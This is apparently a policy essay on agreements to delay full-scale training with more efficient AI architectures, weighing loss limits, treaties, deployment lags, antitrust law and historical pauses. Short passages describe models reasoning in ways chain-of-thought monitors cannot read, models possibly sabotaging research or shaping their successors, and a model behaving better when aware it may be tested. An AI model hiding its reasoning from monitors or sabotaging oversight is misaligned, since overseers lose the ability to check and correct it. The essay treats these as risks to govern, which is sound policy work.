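A loss limit solves several of the problems with using a tenfold rule to trigger a delay. It counts the combined effect of small improvements, nobody has to choose an old design for comparison, and inspectors can apply it without learning how the new architecture works. But it would also stop a company that had discovered nothing and only bought more chips. And like OpenAI's proposed limits on capability, it would not stop a company from using a new architecture for models that stay within the limit.

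Nobody can say in advance how far a tenfold efficiency discovery would lower the loss, because the lowest possible loss is unknown. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for transformers, so ten times the effective compute cuts the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss by about 19%. For a model with a loss of 0.76, a tenfold gain would bring the loss to 0.69 if the lowest possible loss is 0.40, which is inside the range that worries Pachocki, but only to 0.73 if the lowest possible loss is 0.60. Pachocki himself raised this uncertainty as one of four difficulties, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

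### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with his own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" but a poor basis for a limit unless developers deal with three drawbacks. The table gives some of the figures behind the dispute, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little.

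| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, even for models that score worse on capability, because the companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. If the penalties for a passage add up to 300, a company that splits it into 300 tokens reports a loss of 1.0 and a company that splits it into 400 reports 0.75, though both models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference.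 A common test text is harder to arrange because it would have to stay secret so that nobody trained on it, and OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*).

Kaplan first objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws built around pretraining would fit less well as companies turned to other methods.

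In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would miss. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, calculated their losses in a way that doesn't depend on how each model divides text into tokens, and estimated how fast capability rose among models with the same loss. It rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. By that estimate, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over exactly to the leading companies, which would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit stopped them from lowering loss.

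That is a serious weakness in a limit on AI progress as a whole, but it matters less in a rule about architectures. Such a rule is meant to detect designs that learn more from the same amount of computing, and that kind of gain shows up in pretraining loss. If o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan argues, an agreement on architectures would not need to cover it.

His second objection is more damaging. A developer under a loss limit could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing the last phase of training or by training towards a slightly different goal. Customers don't pay for low loss, and reinforcement learning would restore the model's usefulness afterwards. Ivanov gives an extreme case: if developers trained a model to avoid the letter Z completely, its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be highly capable. A tenfold rule has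 the same weakness because its multiplier also comes from comparing losses, and a developer could worsen the new design's loss just as easily.

Kaplan suggests adding a capability index, because a company can lower its score on one only by selling a worse product or by lying. But a developer can score a model only after training it, which is too late for a full-scale model if the agreement is meant to stop full-scale training with the new architecture. Testers could instead train small models of both designs, give them the same reinforcement learning and compare the results. That would catch a developer who had deliberately lowered only the pretraining score, although small models may be too weak for many of the tests.

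Third, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a mistake in the reward for even one can teach a model bad habits. He reports four recent Claude models' scores on an automated test of misbehavior, where lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest pretraining of the four, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan admits that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which could have improved its behavior.

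By contrast, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that lower perplexity and some changes of architecture let models do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. Neither company has shown which effect is larger. Even so, a trigger that counts only efficiency could miss an architecture that saves no computing but makes a model much harder to supervise.

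Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down. That seems right for a delay agreement too. A loss limit is most useful as a backstop, because it would stop a developer who had combined many small improvements or hidden a large one, as long as someone outside the company measured the loss.

### How fast methods are improving

The right threshold depends on how fast methods ordinarily improve, and estimates differ a lot. Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of published language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. The 3,360-fold total from Gundlach and colleagues works out to about 2.1-fold a year. Ordinary progress reaches tenfold in 2.2 years at the higher rate and 3.1 years at the lower rate.

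Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Ho and colleagues used the historical record, in which the developers with the most computing also tended to have the best techniques, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a criticism by Whitfill that correcting for this might lower the estimate about tenfold, to 2,200, which is below Gundlach and colleagues' own total. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem by running experiments, but they didn't test better data selection or better ways of dividing text into tokens, and they had to extrapolate.

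The rest comes from scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that in runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware over ten years. In large runs, the same methods brought gains of thousands of times. No single annual rate therefore applies to everybody, and an agreement that used one would have to state which size of run it describes.

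These estimates also stop in 2023, and progress has sped up since. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many far less. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model in their AI laws. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold.

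The best outside look at the causes is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It adds that METR could not publish Anthropic's own view of how much of the speedup came from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the evidence could help other developers, is understandable, but the redactions leave outsiders without the estimate they need of how much such breakthroughs contributed.

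If the pace of improvement in training efficiency doubled, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. Ordinary progress would then almost reach a limit of tenfold in twelve months, and exceeding the limit would no longer mark a discovery as exceptional. The parties would have to review the limit regularly, perhaps every six months, using figures that the companies now keep secret.

### What the wrong threshold costs

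A threshold that is too low delays many useful improvements that pose little danger. If the threshold were a 1.2-fold efficiency gain, every large laboratory would always have something on hold. Engineers would have a reason to stop measuring their improvements carefully, or to describe a new architecture as a minor adjustment. Inspectors would have to read hundreds of reports to find the one that mattered.

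The cost of a false alarm depends on how much the delayed design would have saved. If a design looks ten times better in small tests but turns out no better at full scale, the delay costs almost nothing, because nobody would have gained by using it. The expensive false alarms are designs that really do cut training costs by a factor of two or three. On a $100 million training run, delaying one of these designs means spending $50 million to $67 million more than necessary.

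A threshold that is too high, or a test that is too small, lets a company train a full-scale model with an architecture that nobody has studied. The mistake is hard to reverse because by the time anyone notices, the model exists and many engineers know the method. The parties can reduce this risk by requiring a new comparison each time a developer scales the design up tenfold. A design that passed at 10^20 FLOP would need another test at 10^21, and so on until the last step before full scale. Together, the test runs would use about 11% as much computing as the final run, and developers already do some of them to predict how a large model will perform.

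Two thresholds would also work better than one. A projected threefold gain could require the developer to run the larger tests, and only a projected tenfold gain would start the delay. The lower threshold could be fairly easy to trigger, because a false alarm there would lead to some extra testing but no delay.

A tenfold efficiency gain is a reasonable threshold for a short delay among companies, but a treaty that limits chips needs a lower one. A threefold gain would shorten the five-year training run on sixteen H100s to 20 months, and some people might be willing to wait that long.

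## Choosing who is bound and which step is forbidden

Once a new architecture crosses the agreed threshold, the agreement could bar its owner from further research on the design, full-scale training with it, use of the resulting model inside the laboratory, or only public release. Banning an earlier step prevents more, but it makes violations harder for other parties to notice.

### What a ban at each step would do

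A ban on research is meant to prevent the discovery or stop it from getting past its first small tests. It would also stop useful work and keep safety researchers from building the small models they need to study. Breaches would be very hard to detect because a researcher can run the tests on a handful of chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing it took to develop each of 36 improvements used in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from China. His analysis suggests that caps on computing alone would do little to stop such work. But he also found that the computing needs of the more demanding improvements double every year, so this research may become easier to notice.

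A ban on full-scale training lets the discoverer find out how good the design is but keeps everyone from building a powerful model with it. The main cost is the lost saving, which is $90 million on a $100 million training run if the design is ten times as efficient. Outsiders can detect a large run, but to find out which architecture it uses, someone has to go on site and read the code.

If only training is banned, research continues and adds to the overhang of unused methods. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) would slow research too, for this reason and because China or others could steal those methods. Phasing in a single architecture would resolve the overhang, but the architecture could be stolen at any point during the delay.

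A ban on internal use addresses the worry that AI will speed up the search for better AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI doing research probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The ban would be expensive for a company under it, which would have paid for a model it couldn't use where it is worth most. A breach would leave records in the company's own logs but nothing that outsiders could see.

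A ban on releasing models that use the new architecture protects people from misuse by outsiders but makes customers wait. Releases are public, but customers who use a model over the internet don't know its architecture, so even a banned release could go unrecognized unless the company published the model itself.

A short delay works best if it mainly prohibits full-scale training, because that is the earliest step that needs a lot of hardware, and the parties can still run small tests to learn about the architecture they are delaying. The ban also prevents internal use and release of a full-scale model, since none would exist.

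### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice about defenses against nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on May 26, 1972, after two and a half years of talks, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. Each government wanted to keep the other from defending its whole territory, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

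The treaty, as summarized in Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, let each country defend one area (two, until a 1974 amendment) with up to 100 launchers and 100 missiles. It banned developing and testing, as well as deploying, systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The two governments monitored each other with satellites and other remote sensors (called "national technical means" in treaties), and a joint commission oversaw compliance.

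Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1972 that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban on "development" began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. Satellites can't see into a laboratory, and Smith gave the difficulty of verifying work there as an important reason for drawing the line at field testing. Either country could therefore do unlimited laboratory research on space weapons that it was not allowed to test in space. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued for a looser reading of the treaty in other respects, but it also took the testimony of the time to mean that "development begins when testing begins".

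The negotiators also had to provide for inventions, since lasers might one day do the work of interceptor missiles. Under Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty, the two governments would discuss specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles" and add those limits to the treaty. On the usual reading, a country could develop and test a laser at a fixed site on land but could deploy it only if the other country agreed to amend the treaty. The general ban covered lasers in space, so neither country could even test one there.

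In 1985 the Reagan administration was working on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to defend the United States against missiles, partly from space. That October Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. Under this new "broad" reading, only deployment needed Soviet agreement.

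Heritage defended the broad reading by arguing that the treaty defined a missile defense by the interceptor missiles, launchers and radars that existed in 1972. It added that a separate statement about future systems suggested the negotiators expected countries to develop them. Opponents replied that the definition described a system as "currently consisting of" those parts, which sounds like a list of examples. They also objected that the Senate had approved the treaty based on the narrower reading.

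The dispute mattered because a ban on testing would have confined SDI to research. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which contains a draft summary by the minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the narrow reading would make SDI "merely an endless, wasteful research program". It also asserted that the Soviet Union had always considered itself free to develop and test such systems.

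In practice the narrow reading won. Secretary of State George Shultz said the United States would follow it in running SDI, according to *Treaty Interpretation by the Executive Branch*, a law professor's article on the dispute. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* lists design studies, laboratory tests, and field tests of components at fixed sites on land as still possible. In 1987 senators introduced a resolution on how to interpret the treaty and a bill to withhold money for developing or testing missile defenses. Both appear in *Antiballistic Missile System Development Limitation Act*, a Congressional Record index entry on GovInfo. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally adopted that reading in 1993. The treaty ended on June 13, 2002, after the United States withdrew, according to NTI, a nuclear security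 nonprofit.

Drafters of an AI agreement could draw the line in the same way, treating small tests as laboratory work and the first large training run as a field test. They would do better to define the boundary in FLOP than to use a word like "development" and explain it at a hearing. The main text should also state how the agreement applies to the testing, training and use of methods not yet invented, with a separate rule for each. The 1985 dispute was possible because a side note covered future inventions but mentioned only deployment.

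The comparison understates the difficulty of verifying an AI agreement in one respect. Realistic tests of interceptors and space lasers have to happen outside, where satellites can observe them. A full-scale training run happens entirely indoors, so an AI agreement can't rely on satellites alone, even if its ban starts at the equivalent of field testing.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The ABM Treaty left laboratory work alone because nobody could check it. MIRI's draft treaty from November 2025 restricts research anyway, and adds rules for training runs that depend on their size:

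| Size of training run | Rule | Use of a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | Allowed by the training rules, but the research rules may forbid it |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report and approval needed before the run starts | Only if it is on the approved-techniques list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for safe uses | Forbidden unless an exception applies |

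Scher and colleagues set a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that existed when the treaty began. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they might stop people from making large changes to them. The limit of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings supports all these rules.

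Anyone planning a training run in the middle range would have to show the treaty's technical body all the code and data beforehand, along with an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on the list of approved techniques, which Scher and colleagues call a whitelist. Their definition of "methods" includes architectures, procedures for adjusting parameters, dividing text into tokens, and selecting or generating data, and much else that goes into training, but excludes prompting a finished model.

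With such a list, nobody has to measure an efficiency multiplier. Tenfold and 1.2-fold improvements are equally forbidden until the technical body adds them, so a developer gains nothing by understating a result or splitting it into parts. But the list would stop ordinary engineering in every run above 10^22 FLOP. That is acceptable in a treaty meant to halt progress for decades, but far too strict for an agreement among companies that want to keep improving their models.

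Article VIII restricts research on methods that would greatly reduce the computing needed for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many unmonitored sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The draft cites American secrecy laws for nuclear research and patents as precedents.

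Article IX covers people who make a restricted discovery by accident. Each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, punishes violations, and runs a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. The agency would pass the reports to the technical body.

### One discovery under the draft

Suppose an engineer at a medical software company is designing a network to read X-rays. She finds an architecture that learns as much as the old one with a tenth of the computing, and a quick test shows that it also works on text. Her research was legal until then because it served a particular medical use. Now she has to report the architecture because it greatly reduces the computing needed for general-purpose AI.

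The discoverer's national agency would record the discovery in its secure system and pass the report to the research division, where every member country has a representative. The draft agreement also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Reporting a discovery in order to contain it would therefore reveal it to the two governments best able to use it. The draft doesn't say how much technical detail a report must contain, and drafters would have to decide that before asking anyone to file one.

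The division would then classify further work on the design as controlled or prohibited. If the work were controlled, safety researchers could study small models with the new design under supervision. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also immediately change the limits on training and on the size of unmonitored clusters, and the boundaries of restricted research, for 30 days. After a discovery that increased efficiency tenfold, that person might lower the training limit from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP so that it still covered the same level of capability. Extending the change would require approval from both the United States and China.

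To use the design in a large run, the engineer's company would have to wait for a place on the list. Either government could veto the addition, and the draft sets no deadline, so the wait could last as long as the treaty.

Now suppose she keeps quiet and trains a general-purpose model on 16 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier for such a cluster, a run of just under 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days. Scher and colleagues, who assume faster arithmetic and better use of the chips, get about a week. With the new architecture, the resulting model is as good as an old-style model trained with almost 10^23 FLOP, which would have needed approval, but her run needs none. She has broken the research rules, but no inspector is there to find out. If the new architecture were a hundred times more efficient than the old one, a run of the same size would match an old-style model at the 10^24 limit.

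The approved-techniques list therefore works well only against those who need a large run. Article VIII is supposed to fill that gap, but in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) described verifying the research ban as one of the plan's weak points. Scher and colleagues hope to monitor people instead of chips. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Interviews, checks on who employs these people, and auditors inside the riskiest organizations would help. *Article IX*, a version of the same article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have governments monitor researchers' whereabouts, which is a heavy burden on people who may have done nothing wrong.

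A research ban that nobody can fully verify might still slow progress a lot. Scher and colleagues point out that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and that countries could begin by restricting publication and funding. If nobody can publish, get a grant or build a career on more efficient architectures, fewer people will look for them. But this doesn't reassure a government that fears another country's secret program, since a state can pay its own researchers and exempt them from its laws.

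### Deployment lags

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much lighter restriction, on internal use. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines two versions. Under a deployment lag, a company may use a model for AI research only if the model is at least a set number of months old, or no more capable than the models the company had that long ago. Under a deployment freeze, a company may not use any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research.

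Under a lag, a company with an architecture ten times as efficient could test it, train a full-scale model with it and sell that model immediately. It would only have to keep the model from working on AI research until the wait was over. Its human engineers could keep using the architecture in further models, with help from older AI. The lag therefore delays the better model's help in finding the next architecture, but not the use of the current one.

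AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggested a lag of perhaps nine months. One reason was that models may become able to sabotage research or shape their successors to suit themselves, and a lag delays their chance to do so. The public would also tend to get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, which gives people time to find its faults. A lag has the largest effect if AI is speeding up research a great deal, so those who doubt that it is would lose little by agreeing.

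annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a shorter wait could work. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model. For each copy it wants to test, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact parameters. The developer may then use that copy only for safety tests until a fixed number of days has passed. Training continues meanwhile. If the wait stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer copies, and unused methods would build up. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own in November.

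To enforce a lag, auditors would have to decide whether a given task counts as AI research, and Dean and Larsen (2026) admit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the boundary is hard to define. Their definition covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any use of AI within the company that supports this work. Lifland adds that a company could evade the lag by having an outside firm do the research with the new model and then taking back the results, or by using a competitor's new model for its own research. Auditors would therefore need to account for all of a company's chips, including those that serve customers.

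The AI Futures Project slightly favors an alternative, a cap on the share of a company's computing that goes into improving AI. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts this share from 66% to 20% and uses most of the freed computing to serve customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a shorter version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI research takes off. With fewer chips for experiments, companies would probably find fewer new architectures, but they could use any they did find. elifland and romeo would combine the cap with a lag, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect once AI does most of the research.

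California may try both. In December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would apply a cap and a lag to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. During the lag, a developer could train the new model further, test it and sell access to it. But it could not use the model to automate research, or use the model's output to materially improve its architectures or training methods.

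The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but warn that this exemption could make the lag nearly useless as methods improve. If a new architecture made training ten times more efficient, a company could use just under 10^25 FLOP to train a model as good as an old-style model trained with almost 10^26. The company could use it for AI research the same day, while its older, weaker models above 10^25 FLOP might still be subject to the lag. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. If a legislature needs a lower limit to spare small developers, it could base the limit on capability, which a more efficient architecture can't get around so easily.

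Under the long-term rule the AI Futures Project prefers in its August proposal, independent assessors would estimate how much risk of catastrophe each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum. The rule would forbid no particular step. Companies would have a reason to agree on architectures that were safer but ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower their risk scores. This is the right incentive for a company deciding whether to use a new design. But the assessors would have to estimate the risk of an architecture nobody has yet used at full scale, and companies would press them for low estimates.

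### Who can make the promise

An individual researcher can promise not to work on a kind of architecture, and groups of scientists have made similar promises before. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some recombinant DNA experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that scientists may restrict themselves when they aren't sure they can contain a new danger.

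A similar pledge by AI researchers could matter, because few people have the experience to lead a frontier project. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. But a company researcher usually doesn't own the discovery or control the chips, so if she refuses to scale it up, her employer can give the work to someone else. Individual promises are most useful at the research step, before anyone else knows the idea.

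A company can bind its whole staff and control how its chips are used, so it can credibly promise not to start a full-scale training run. An agreement among a handful of companies could cover most frontier AI development in the United States without waiting for a treaty, but it couldn't bind a new competitor or an engineer who left to join one.

States can bind everyone in their territory and punish people who never agreed to anything. MIRI's draft makes each government responsible for the part of a project that happens within its borders. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three governments have to stop it. But states can refuse to join, and as of December 2026 the two most important show little sign of joining.

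Binding only American companies might hold China back more than the usual estimates suggest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn from American models and use methods that Americans discover. A new architecture that an American company discovered but did not use would help Chinese companies only if it leaked or they found it themselves. Such a delay would therefore depend as much on good security as on the promise.

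### The antitrust problem

American companies that made this promise to one another might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without asking whether the companies had a good reason. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example of a per se violation, and that a joint pause in developing and releasing AI looks a lot like such an agreement.

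The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. The risk is intermediate if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

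He identifies a conflict between making a pause effective and keeping it legal. Rivals will trust a pause if it includes firm commitments, notice to the others, verification and penalties, but those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement and what its terms were.

A delay on one architecture might be easier to defend under antitrust law than a general pause. The companies could argue that they hadn't limited output, because they could still train and sell models with the old design. But they would have agreed not to adopt a method that could cut their training costs by 90%, and customers might pay more as a result. In a similar case in 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. Those controls would have protected the public, whereas an AI company would argue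 that the delay itself does so.

That argument might not succeed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. Many companies would stay out of an agreement even if they might eventually defend it successfully in court.

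Federal regulators could reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked for protection for joint work on AI safety. Felstead wants the guidance to describe when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. This description would help companies plan, although it would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits.

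A statute would solve most of the problem. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. The same would be true of a statutory delay on new architectures. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because an industry with so few leading firms could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. A narrow law could require any joint delay to cover only architectures above the threshold, end on a stated date unless a regulator renewed it, and leave prices and sales of existing models alone.

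Until Congress or the regulators act, the shared-auditor arrangement is probably the most that American companies can attempt together. Each would sign its own contract, promising to report large efficiency gains to the auditor and not to start full-scale training with the new design until the auditor had finished a set of tests. The contracts should not make one company's wait depend on another's actions. That would lower the legal risk, but each company would have to accept that rivals might not sign.

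## Setting the length of the delay and the terms for ending it

If a company promises not to train a full-scale model with a new architecture until an auditor has tested it, the company needs to know what happens if the auditor never finishes. Drafters could end the delay on a fixed date or once a condition is met, such as the architecture passing a test. They could also ban the architecture indefinitely, with periodic reviews. Biologists and AI companies have tried versions of all three.

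### Dates, conditions and open-ended bans

With a fixed end date, nobody has to decide after the signing when the delay should end. Companies can plan around the date, and they are more willing to sign if they know the most they can lose. But the date may arrive before the safety work is done. The parties can then extend the delay, as flu researchers did with their 2012 pause on H5N1 experiments, which was planned for 60 days and lasted a year. But after an extension, somebody has to decide when the work is finished, which the fixed date was supposed to avoid.

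Ending the delay when a condition is met ties its length to its purpose. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, favored this approach in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing AI means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

At present, the company itself usually judges whether it has met the standards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

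A company can withdraw a condition it set for itself. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but the company dropped that commitment in early 2026. Firstpost, an Indian news site, quotes Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An outside judge can't rewrite the condition so easily, but the condition may be impossible to meet. If an auditor had to certify that a new architecture was safe, the delay might never end, because nobody can certify that the transformer is safe either.

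Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would halt AI development until it can continue without the risks of extinction, war and misuse that worry them. They give no test for when that would be, so the ban continues unless governments act to end it. That is the right default for people who think one mistake could be fatal, but the ban could become permanent out of habit. Officials who lift a ban are blamed for any accident that follows, but they are rarely blamed for a cure that never arrived because they kept it. Regular reviews help only if reviewers must justify keeping the ban as well as lifting it.

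### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists worked out how to join genes from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. Some feared that a laboratory might accidentally give a common gut bacterium a gene that caused cancer. On July 26, 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumors.

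Berg and his colleagues wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. They could not enforce it, though Berg later wrote that biologists universally observed it. They also called for an international meeting early the following year, so people knew roughly when the pause would be reconsidered.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, held that meeting at Asilomar in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. They still didn't know how large the hazards were, but they agreed that the riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger its containment should be. Precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Most experiments could go ahead on those terms, seven months after the letter, while the most dangerous stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH),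 the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines on June 23, 1976, but these bound only researchers whose institutions received NIH funding.

Better evidence about the hazards came after the pause. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By then NIH had already begun to relax its rules.

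The pause could end on time because Berg and his colleagues had allowed it to end once the hazards were either better understood or contained, and containment alone was enough. An agreement on AI architectures could likewise let a delay end once the company's monitoring has been shown to work on the new design, even if nobody yet understands why the design learns so efficiently. But Berg's colleagues had less money at stake than AI companies do. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, started in 1976, after the pause was over.

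### The pause on gain-of-function research

On October 17, 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the American government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. People call this "gain-of-function" research because the virus gains an ability. The government also asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily.

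The pause was to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. According to *Nature*, it initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. An outside firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. The firm could identify which experiments were riskier than others, but the data on laboratory accidents were too poor for it to estimate the likelihood of a pandemic with much confidence. In May 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small part of the research was worrying enough to need extra oversight. Officials took another 19 months to produce the final rules.

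NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, after more than three years. Under the new rules, a government panel would review each of the most dangerous proposals before anyone funded it. So the pause ended when a procedure was ready, and the panel was left to decide whether such experiments were worth the risk. It reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years.

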